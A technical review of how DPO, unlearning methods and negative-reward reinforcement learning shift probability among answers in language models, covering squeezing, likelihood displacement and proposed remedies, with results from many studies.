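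Direct preference optimization (DPO) can easily penalise answers that the model was already unlikely to write, because the rejected answers often come from people or other models. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with roughly 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of these examples, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, ChatGPT's rewordings of both, answers to other questions, and unrelated or scrambled sentences.

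DPO widened the gap between preferred and rejected answers, as intended, but the whole collection of answers became less likely. The missing probability went to the tokens that the model already ranked first. The researchers measured this by adding up the log-probability of the model's top choice for the next token at each position in the preferred answer. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the data. By comparison, ordinary training on the preferred answers raised the log-probability of those answers from −130 to −90.

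These top choices need not form a sentence, because each is predicted from the preceding words of the preferred answer, not from the model's own earlier choices. The measurement therefore shows that the distributions became much sharper, but not what the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharpening could explain why models repeat phrases after long off-policy preference training. A model can fall into a loop more easily when one token dominates at each position.

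They tested the idea by making the rejected answers more likely before DPO began. For two epochs, they trained one copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B on both preferred and rejected answers and another on preferred answers only. They then trained both copies identically with DPO. Before DPO, ChatGPT favoured the first copy's answers over the second's in 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT favoured them in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%.

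The top-token sum also rose more slowly in the copy that had seen the rejected answers, and degenerate output was less common. This supports the claim that squeezing damages preference training. The evidence on repetition is weaker, because the win rates exclude degenerate answers. Preferred answers can also become less likely for a reason other than squeezing. A network may represent preferred and rejected answers so similarly that penalizing the rejected answer lowers the probability of both, which researchers study as likelihood displacement.

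### How the output becomes gibberish

When the logits are free parameters, penalising A cannot by itself make gibberish the most likely output. Each step widens the gap between a likely alternative and an unlikely one, so D can never overtake B or C. After five steps, D is less likely than it was at the start. In real models, however, gradient ascent does end in gibberish. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied it to Llama 3.2 1B and then asked the model about the professions of a fictitious author's parents. It repeated the word "always" over and over.

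Part of the explanation is that a network uses the same weights at every position. In the classifier that Ren and Sutherland analysed, the effect on other inputs follows directly from the update rule. If φ(x) is the feature vector of an input x, then penalising y on x changes the logit of any other output v on a second input x′ by

η (φ(x) · φ(x′)) p_v(x)

The probability in this expression is computed on x, the input in the training step. A token that fits x therefore gets a boost on x′ whenever the two inputs have similar features, even if the token makes no sense there. An ordinary word that is often a plausible alternative in the forget set, but seldom the penalised word, can accumulate these boosts from many examples and may then take over positions where it does not belong.

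Repeated steps make this worse because gradient ascent's updates do not shrink. As the penalised token's probability approaches zero, the total increase in the other logits per step approaches η. In deep networks the features change as well, so the formula for x′ describes only a single step in a simplified model.

Measurements on language models fit this account of shared weights. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) used gradients to estimate how each unlearning step changes performance on different data. Under gradient ascent, the harm to performance on other data closely matched the effect on the forget set in both size and timing.

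Output can also become meaningless in two different ways. YSS and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems, but let only certain tokens contribute to the updates. They classed a token as likely if its probability was at least C, the threshold from the four-answer example, and as unlikely otherwise.

Penalising only unlikely tokens from failed answers lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token. Rewards often improved at first, but then the model collapsed into confident text that was repetitive or generic. Penalising only likely tokens raised entropy, and the output became increasingly random. Qwen3-4B showed similar trends.

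The four-answer example can explain the random text. Under this rule, training stops penalising A once A is no longer likely, then penalises whichever answer has replaced it. Each small step slightly raises the probability of D and flattens the distribution. With four answers, an even distribution would give gibberish a probability of 0.25. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, it would give gibberish nearly all of the probability, even though no meaningless token would be more likely than any other token.

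### Measurements in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually penalises answers the model has just produced. These are seldom very unlikely answers, so squeezing should be weaker than in off-policy preference training. Huo and colleagues looked for squeezing in Qwen2.5-Math models they trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each problem, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest.

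Their most direct test used greedy answers, which a model writes by always choosing the most likely next token. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average log-probability of these answers was −124.3 for the original model, −122.4 after GRPO and −121.9 after GSPO, a related method. These increases are much smaller than the rise of 50 in Ren and Sutherland's preference training, although the two measures are not identical. Reinforcement learning also raises the probability of correct answers directly, so the penalties may have caused little of even this small increase.

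The results on the 2025 problems are inconclusive. Log-probability rose from −120.7 to −115.0, but three separately trained models have the same value to seven decimal places, which suggests a reporting error. The sampled answers show no sign of squeezing either. A loss of variety would have raised their average similarity, which was 88.3 for the original model and 88.2 after GRPO.

Pass@128 is the share of problems for which at least one of 128 sampled answers is correct. GRPO training on 3,000 problems lowered the average pass@128 across five competition benchmarks from 40.0% to 36.7% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but raised it from 34.7% to 48.0% for the model with 7 billion. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's distribution was sharper to begin with and therefore more prone to squeezing, but they did not test this.

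Their remedy, SPS, alternates GRPO with short periods in which the model trains to reproduce some of its own sampled answers, favoring unlikely ones. It brought Pass@128 to 42.0% for the smaller model and 50.0% for the larger. It also returned the log-probability on the 2024 problems to −124.3 and lowered the similarity of answers to 86.8. SPS seems to make answers more varied, but it is less certain that it does so by reversing squeezing, because the measurements show so little squeezing.

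Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, estimated what a model could lose if squeezing were severe. They fed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the reference solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, one token at a time. The model's most likely token matched the next token in the solution 83.8% of the time, and one of its eight most likely tokens did so 97.5% of the time. They concluded that squeezing all the probability onto the most likely token would eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning paths. This estimate is probably too high, because when the most likely token differs from the reference, it may still be a correct way to continue.

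Yeo and colleagues tested the value of the alternatives more directly. They cut off incorrect answers from Qwen3-4B-Base at different places and had the model finish them again. The new answers were correct 7.0% of the time when the model restarted where it had been confident, compared with 16.3% where it had been uncertain. Penalties at uncertain positions could therefore suppress continuations that would have led to a correct answer, so Yeo and colleagues weaken penalties there and strengthen them where the model is confident.

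### Paraphrases of the forgotten answer

In unlearning, the penalised text usually starts out likely because the model has memorised it. As in the four-answer example, the next-likeliest answers should then gain probability. For a memorised fact, these tend to be other ways of stating the same fact. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* makes this point about single words, where a model that loses one word expresses the same idea with a synonym.

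Li and colleagues found the same problem with whole answers. They used NPO to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of the invented authors in TOFU. One question asked which language an author writes in. The original answer said that the author typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability score for the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word-overlap score fell from 1.00 to 0.20. By those measures the model had forgotten most of the answer, but it still named the correct language.

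To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues collected a range of answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. They then used a language model to rate how close each answer was in meaning to the text that unlearning was meant to remove. The most likely answers were the closest. The model's answers after NPO were almost as close as that top group, and considerably closer than those of a model never trained on text about the authors.

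The researchers also tracked the probability of each group during training. Both gradient ascent and NPO initially made the most likely group more probable. This gain lasted under NPO but disappeared under gradient ascent as the model collapsed. NPO makes weaker updates on text the model has already forgotten, which protects the model from collapse but can also leave the paraphrases probable.

Li and colleagues also call this shift in probability the squeezing effect, although at first it resembles the penalty on A more than the penalty on D. That difference may explain an apparent conflict with Ren and Sutherland, who found that rewordings of rejected answers became less likely during DPO. Their rejected answers were probably unlikely from the start, and their rewordings came from ChatGPT. Li and colleagues instead followed paraphrases that were the model's own most likely alternatives,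 which gain probability when a likely answer loses it.

Li and colleagues tried two ways of penalising the paraphrases too. The first spreads the penalty at each position over the forgotten token and the model's other top choices. The second samples confident answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. With both methods, the probability of the original answer and of its most likely alternatives fell throughout training. A language model also rated the resulting answers as more natural than those of earlier methods.

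The improvement in benchmark scores was smaller. On a combined measure of forgetting and general usefulness for TOFU, adding sampled answers raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 0.58 with NPO to 0.61, compared with 0.64 for a model never trained on the authors to be forgotten. With 8 billion parameters, the score rose only from 0.63 to 0.64.

The benefit was clearer on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. NPO and the sampled-answer method both lowered accuracy on the biology questions to near the 0.25 expected from guessing. But NPO also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 0.58 to 0.44, while the sampled-answer method lowered it only to 0.54. Every method in these comparisons also trained on retained data.

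## Rejected answers in preference training

DPO pairs every rejected answer with a preferred one, but it doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer more likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. A model can widen that gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls more.

For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, let Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ be the changes in their log-probabilities relative to the reference model. The loss is

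L_DPO = the average of −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)) over all pairs

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive constant. With β = 0.1, two very different outcomes can have the same loss:

| | log p(y⁺) | log p(y⁻) | Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer gains | −15 | −30 | 13 | 0.24 |
| Both answers lose | −25 | −40 | 13 | 0.24 |

When both answers lose probability, the preferred one ends up about 150 times less likely than it was at the start. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers even though training has lowered the loss. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

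If the logits could be adjusted freely, the preferred answer would always gain probability, so displacement must come from the parameters that different answers share. Suppose that training prefers B over A in the earlier four-answer example. Raising log p_B lowers the logits of C and D, and lowering log p_A raises them by the same amount, so they don't change. B's logit rises and A's falls equally. If each moves by one, B's probability goes from 0.30 to 0.68.

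### One prompt and one word

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on training with many examples or long answers, or on the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues ran an experiment that removed most of these possible causes. They took statements from a dataset called Persona and had models reply with a single word to show whether they agreed. After a round of supervised training on the preferred words, they ran DPO on just one prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of words.

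The preferred word lost probability in every case. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten runs:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
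| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

The size of the fall in probability is a poor guide to the harm. Llama-3-8B's preferred "Yes" lost 0.96, the most in the table, but the model moved to tokens with the same meaning, such as lower-case "yes". Gemma-2B's "No" lost only 0.21, yet some of that went to words with the opposite meaning. These reversals in meaning occurred when the preferred and rejected words were similar.

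Razin and colleagues got similar results without the supervised training, and also with IPO, a related loss that aims for a gap of fixed size. Displacement therefore does not require long answers, a large dataset or prior supervised training.

### How "Yes" gains when "No" is preferred to "Never"

A language model computes each logit as the dot product of two vectors. The hidden embedding h represents the text so far, and each token z has its own unembedding w_z. When DPO trains on a pair of single tokens, it moves h in the direction w⁺ − w⁻, the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' unembeddings. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

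w_z · (w⁺ − w⁻)

An invented case with one dimension shows what can go wrong. Place "Yes" at 2, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, which points towards "Yes". A step of size one has these effects:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | +2 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| No (preferred) | −1 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
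| Never (rejected) | −2 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss requires, but the model now favours "Yes". The two words' shared negative meaning cancels out of the difference between them, and what remains happens to point towards "Yes".

Real unembeddings have many dimensions, and training also changes them, which raises the preferred token's probability. Razin and colleagues analysed both effects together in a simplified model whose hidden embeddings can change freely. They proved that the preferred token's probability rises less, or falls more, the more its unembedding overlaps with the rejected token's and the more the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with w⁺ − w⁻. Their analysis covers the direction of change at a given moment, not the whole course of training.

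For longer answers, the overlap between the two answers' hidden embeddings matters as well. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model uses to predict each token of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term measures how much the two answers overlap. The second measures how strongly an update on the preferred answer supports that answer. Subtracting it lowers the score of pairs in which this support is strong. The exact theory gives each pair of token positions its own weight, between −2 and 2. CHES sets all these weights to 1, because most of them were positive in practice.

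To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher CHES scores, and became more likely in the groups with low scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

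### Training a model to refuse

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They took requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers were of the same type, a separate reward model chose between them.

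DPO then made the models refuse less often. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Safety training often involves a trade-off with helpfulness, but no part of this training rewarded helpful answers.

The models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of requests both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair resembles preferring "No" over "Never". As the model learns to make one refusal less likely, the other becomes less likely too. The answers came from the model itself, so on-policy sampling did not prevent this.

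Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards raising the likelihood of preferred answers, prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates substantially more. DPO on human-labelled answers from a range of other models also avoided displacement.

Filtering probably worked better than the supervised term because it removed the near-identical pairs that caused the problem. The supervised term makes preferred refusals more likely again, but the model still trains on those pairs, whose differences have little to do with refusing. Most of the pairs left after filtering contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. The adjustment for length matters because the hidden embeddings of different answers usually point in similar directions, so longer rejected answers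 get higher raw scores regardless of their meaning.

The filter discarded 95% of the data. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when more was kept. Razin and colleagues did not test whether the method helps with general instruction following, where a developer may need more of the data.

Other papers object to discarding similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs are useful if training handles them differently, and reports better results from a staged curriculum than from two repairs that add a term to the DPO loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps near-identical pairs, but uses them to compare possible updates instead of putting them into the usual loss. For example, comparing two refusals can still show which is more polite, even if the pair is a poor way to teach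 refusal.

### What the DPO loss permits

DPO's loss can approach its minimum even if the model gives the preferred answers almost no probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a model with a separate parameter for each answer and a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair. The loss approaches its minimum whenever the total probability of the rejected answers goes to zero and each preferred answer keeps some probability, however small. The model can then give nearly all of its probability to answers that are not in the data.

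According to Fisch and colleagues, the constant β can slow the approach to such a solution but cannot rule it out. They consider the setting fairly realistic because preference datasets usually contain only one judgement per pair and language models have far more parameters than there are examples.

The theorem shows that the loss allows bad solutions, but it doesn't show that training reaches them. In the same setting, ordinary gradient descent from the reference model would raise the probability of every preferred answer, for the reason given in the four-answer example. Training can reach the bad solutions only if the answers share parameters.

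Fisch and colleagues also analyse such a case in a bag-of-words model, where an answer's probability depends only on how often it contains each word. Suppose the model is trained to prefer "clear short answer" over "dull short answer". The shared words cancel, so the weight of "clear" rises and the weight of "dull" falls. Because "clear clear clear" contains the favoured word three times, with enough training it takes almost all the probability, including that of the preferred answer. Real language models take word order into account, but the example shows how training on a comparison between two sensible answers can make repetitive nonsense more likely.

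### Why the built-in KL term is too weak

DPO's loss is derived from a reinforcement-learning objective that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL term in that objective penalises moving away from the reference model, but DPO's loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset, so it does not check the probabilities of most other possible answers.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that exactly the same loss follows from a different problem, in which the KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If t is an answer's current probability divided by its reference probability, its share of the penalty is proportional to

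t log t

which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. In a full KL divergence, the probabilities must sum to one, so a fall in some answers means a rise in others, which the penalty also counts. With the unseen answers left out, the penalty is smallest when every answer in the dataset has lost 63% of its probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that the best solution to this restricted problem leaves each of those answers with at most 37% of its original probability, provided that some unseen answer has at least as high a reward.

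A KL penalty over all answers can still be too weak if the data is limited. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers. The reference model gives a decent answer half the time, and two rare answers, one excellent and one bad, 5% of the time each. With ten labelled pairs, there is about a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears, so the data cannot show which of them is good.

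If the model guesses wrongly, DPO with β = 0.1 gives almost all the probability to the bad answer:

| Answer | True reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| Rare and excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

DPO makes both answers in the data, the decent one and the poor one, less likely, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. Under χPO, the alternative Huang and colleagues propose, the average rises to 0.36, even though the model has made the same wrong guess.

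χPO replaces log t in the DPO loss with t + log t. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more than the KL divergence does. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a KL penalty allows an answer to become up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model. The chi-squared penalty limits this to a factor of roughly 11. A larger β would restrain DPO as well, but it would also stop the model from learning much from good data.

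Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with one based on (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the answer keeps its original probability. They compared the resulting method, SquaredPO, with DPO and χPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 then judged the summaries against those of the model before training:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
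|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO did much worse with longer training, while SquaredPO performed about the same. But SquaredPO's win rate of 51% is barely better than no training, so the experiment is evidence that it prevents damage, not that it teaches the model much. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

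Pipano and colleagues also tracked individual preferred answers. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred answers still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. According to the theory, the penalty's lowest point must be at t = 1 or above to prevent displacement, but Pipano and colleagues have not proved that this is sufficient.

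Fisch and colleagues propose training a separate reward model first, then training the language model to match the difference between the two answers' rewards. Because that difference is finite, training does not push the model to widen the gap between the answers indefinitely. The method worked about as well as DPO on ordinary preference data, and better on data in which a summary's length was a misleading predictor of whether people preferred it. Because the reward model may be wrong, the researchers also tested more cautious versions with an explicit KL penalty.

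### Rewarding the preferred answer directly

The most obvious fix is to add a term to the loss for the preferred answer's own likelihood. One version adds the supervised loss on preferred answers, and another, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The DPO loss alone doesn't change when both answers become less likely by the same factor, but either added term can raise the loss when this happens.

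Measured gains are mixed. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained three models on UltraFeedback and had a language model compare the models' answers with GPT-4's, correcting for length. They also tested their own method, N-DPO, which penalises any change in the combined, length-adjusted probability of the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer's probability falls, the preferred answer's must rise to avoid the penalty.

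| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

DPO-Positive barely changed the performance of two models and made the third worse. The supervised term cut Llama's win rate by more than three-quarters. A likely reason is that it teaches the model to copy the dataset's preferred answers. Those answers were written by other models and may be worse than Llama's own, even when they are better than the rejected answers they were paired with.

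The same repairs did better on general knowledge and reasoning tests. Plain DPO lowered the average score of all three models by 1.6 to 3.3 points, while DPO-Positive raised it by 0.8 to 1.4. Adding the supervised term raised Mistral's average by 3.9 points but lowered OLMo's by 4.9. N-DPO was the only repair that beat plain DPO on both the win rate and the average test score for all three models. However, Im and colleagues developed N-DPO themselves, and they chose every method's settings using an older version of the same instruction-following benchmark.

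A supervised term is not a general solution in theory either. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO still fails in their four-answer example with this term added. The term can help keep the answers in the data likely, as it did in the refusal experiment, but it does not specify how uncertain the model should be about other answers.

### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

Another repair leaves the training signal for the preferred answer unchanged and reduces the penalty on rejected answers that have already become unlikely. DPO does this to some extent because its gradient shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens, but it shrinks slowly. With β = 0.1, the gradient is still at about 40% of its initial strength when the preferred answer has become a million times more likely relative to the rejected one. The reduction also applies equally to both answers, so the training signal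 for the preferred answer weakens as well.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* multiplies Δ⁻, the rejected answer's change in log-probability, by a weight between zero and one. The weight falls as the typical probability of the rejected answer's tokens drops below a threshold, usually 0.1. When the weight is near zero, training can lower the loss almost only by making the preferred answer more likely, so the method shifts from comparing two answers to training towards a positive target.

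Experiments on Pythia-410M, a small open model, measured changes in log-probability after training on conversations from Anthropic's preference dataset:

| Method | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers | Gap between preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| DPO after supervised training on both answers | −12.2 | −20.3 | +8.9 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | +8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
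| Gradient-Gated DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

The gate reversed the fall in the probability of preferred answers and protected most of the unrelated ones, although the gap grew less than under DPO. Plain DPO would look like the best method in the table if the gap were the only measure. Cal-DPO, which steers the log-probability changes towards fixed targets, achieved almost as much without a gate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting the gap, which all three of the more successful methods do in some way.

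Ren and Sutherland proposed supervised training on both answers as a remedy for the squeezing effect, but here it did not help keep the preferred answers likely. They found that it improved win rates. Both results can hold, since a model can write better answers while the ones in the dataset become less likely.

Models that answer questions about images have the same problem. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same weight, again based on the average log-probability of the rejected answer's tokens. They first train the model on good answers while discouraging overconfidence, then run the weighted version of DPO, mainly on rejected answers the model itself produced.

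On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.6 with the full method, 86.2 with supervised training and 84.9 with plain DPO, the same as before training. On a standard measure of image captions, it scored 142.6 with the full method and 136.9 with DPO. These averages over five runs are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from the weight, because the method also changes the initial training and the source of rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the weight, based on further tests that removed parts of the method.

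### When displacement is harmless

Developers have used DPO successfully for years, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction following. A question may have thousands of good answers, so a model can stop producing one wording without becoming less useful. In the Reddit experiment, the model was already less likely to produce the preferred summaries after one pass through the data, but DPO's win rate was still slightly above 50%, and the clear damage came with further training.

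A large drop in an answer's probability can also come from a few tokens. Im and colleagues measured how DPO changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's log-probability for each token in its training answers. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall in an answer was typically around 10. A fall of 10 on one token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same. If that token was an odd choice, avoiding it may be an improvement.

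Some papers report displacement even though the preferred answer did not become less likely than it was at the start of training. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, describes a preferred answer whose implied reward rose early in DPO training and then declined to about +2. A positive value means that the answer was still more likely than under the reference model, so this is not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition, although a longer run might have produced it.

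The refusal experiment was different because answers were either safe or unsafe, and most pairs compared two answers of the same kind. A developer who tracked only the loss would have thought training had succeeded, and could not have told from the falling log-probability of preferred refusals whether other refusals or harmful answers were replacing them. Razin and colleagues found out by sampling new answers and counting the refusals.

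## Negative rewards in language model reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that a model can improve by avoidance alone comes from reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from MATH, a dataset of high-school competition questions. They updated the model only on its own wrong answers in one run, a method they call negative sample reinforcement (NSR), and only on its right answers in another. They compared both runs with GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older standard algorithm that also learns from both right and wrong answers.

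The table compares results at one attempt (Pass@1) and at 256 attempts (Pass@256). The last row shows a mixed method that gives right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
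| Wrong answers only (NSR) | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, NSR came within a point of PPO's score with one attempt per problem, and its score with 256 attempts did not drop from before training. After training on right answers alone, the model solved fewer problems with many attempts than it had before training. The AIME results point the same way, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

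In a second model, Qwen3-4B, NSR's penalties seem to have brought out an ability that the model already had from earlier training. Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. NSR raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, almost the same as the 94.5 it scored with thinking switched on before this training.

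### Why penalties on fresh answers can be enough

Negative sample reinforcement (NSR) trains on fresh samples from the model, so its average push against a wrong token with probability p is p(1 − p). This push shrinks toward zero as the token becomes unlikely, while the push from gradient ascent stays steady. The factor 1 − p also keeps the update small when the model is almost certain of a token. Wrong answers contain many such tokens because they consist mostly of ordinary grammar and correct notation. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, NSR stops training on it.

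NSR minimizes the total probability of all wrong answers to a problem. This objective cannot fall below zero, whereas the gradient ascent objective has no lower bound. Since every answer is either right or wrong, lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises that of right answers by the same amount. Averaged over everything the model might write, training only on wrong answers therefore produces the same update as training only on right answers. This is an instance of a more general rule, which *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes as well known, that adding a constant to every reward does not change the average update if the answers come from the current model.

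The two methods can still give different results, because a real batch contains only a few answers. Suppose a problem has two right answers, X and Y, and one wrong answer, Z. With a step size of 1 and freely adjustable logits, a single update has these effects:

| | X (right) | Y (right) | Z (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| After rewarding X | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
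| After penalising Z | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

Rewarding X helps more at first, but it makes Y, the other right answer, less likely. Penalising Z makes both more likely. If training always sampled X and Y in proportion to their probabilities, the rewards for Y would make up for the probability it loses when X is rewarded. But there is a 43% chance that eight sampled answers will not include Y. A right answer that is missing from a few batches becomes less likely, so it is more likely to be missing from the next ones. This probably explains much of the lost variety in Zhu and colleagues' results. The entropy of the model's predictions fell quickly when it trained on right answers and stayed close to its original level under NSR.

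### What the sampling does not protect

The factor p appears only in the average over many samples. Zhu and colleagues' training code divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. This cancels the factor p, so a single sampled token receives a push of about 1 − p. The model will seldom sample a wrong token that has a probability of one in a thousand, but when it does, training will push that token down with almost full strength.

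The experiments also used clipping and a small entropy bonus as safeguards. Clipping stopped the penalty on a token once its probability had fallen to 80% of what it was when the model wrote the answer. Each batch was used for several updates, so without clipping the later updates could have kept penalising a token that had already become much less likely. The loss included the entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.0001. Zhu and colleagues used no KL penalty in the NSR runs because they found that the model did better without one.

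Even with these safeguards, NSR's performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long runs may need some reward for right answers. The mixed method, which gives right answers a weight of 0.1, did not show this decline, and it matched PPO's Pass@1 on MATH.

### Other models and unfamiliar tasks

Zhu and colleagues mostly used Qwen models that were already good at mathematics. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with tasks the models were weak at. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems or logic puzzles for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. SynLogic is a set of artificial puzzles, and KOR-Bench tests reasoning with rules a model is unlikely to have learned in earlier training.

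| Model and test | Before | Right and wrong answers | Wrong only | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

On the puzzles, training on wrong answers (NSR) produced no gain, while training on right answers alone produced more than half of the full gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that NSR works when a model can already solve a task within several attempts. Llama doesn't fully fit this pattern, because they class it as poorly suited to mathematics, yet NSR produced most of its gain in mathematics and slightly more than training on right answers did.

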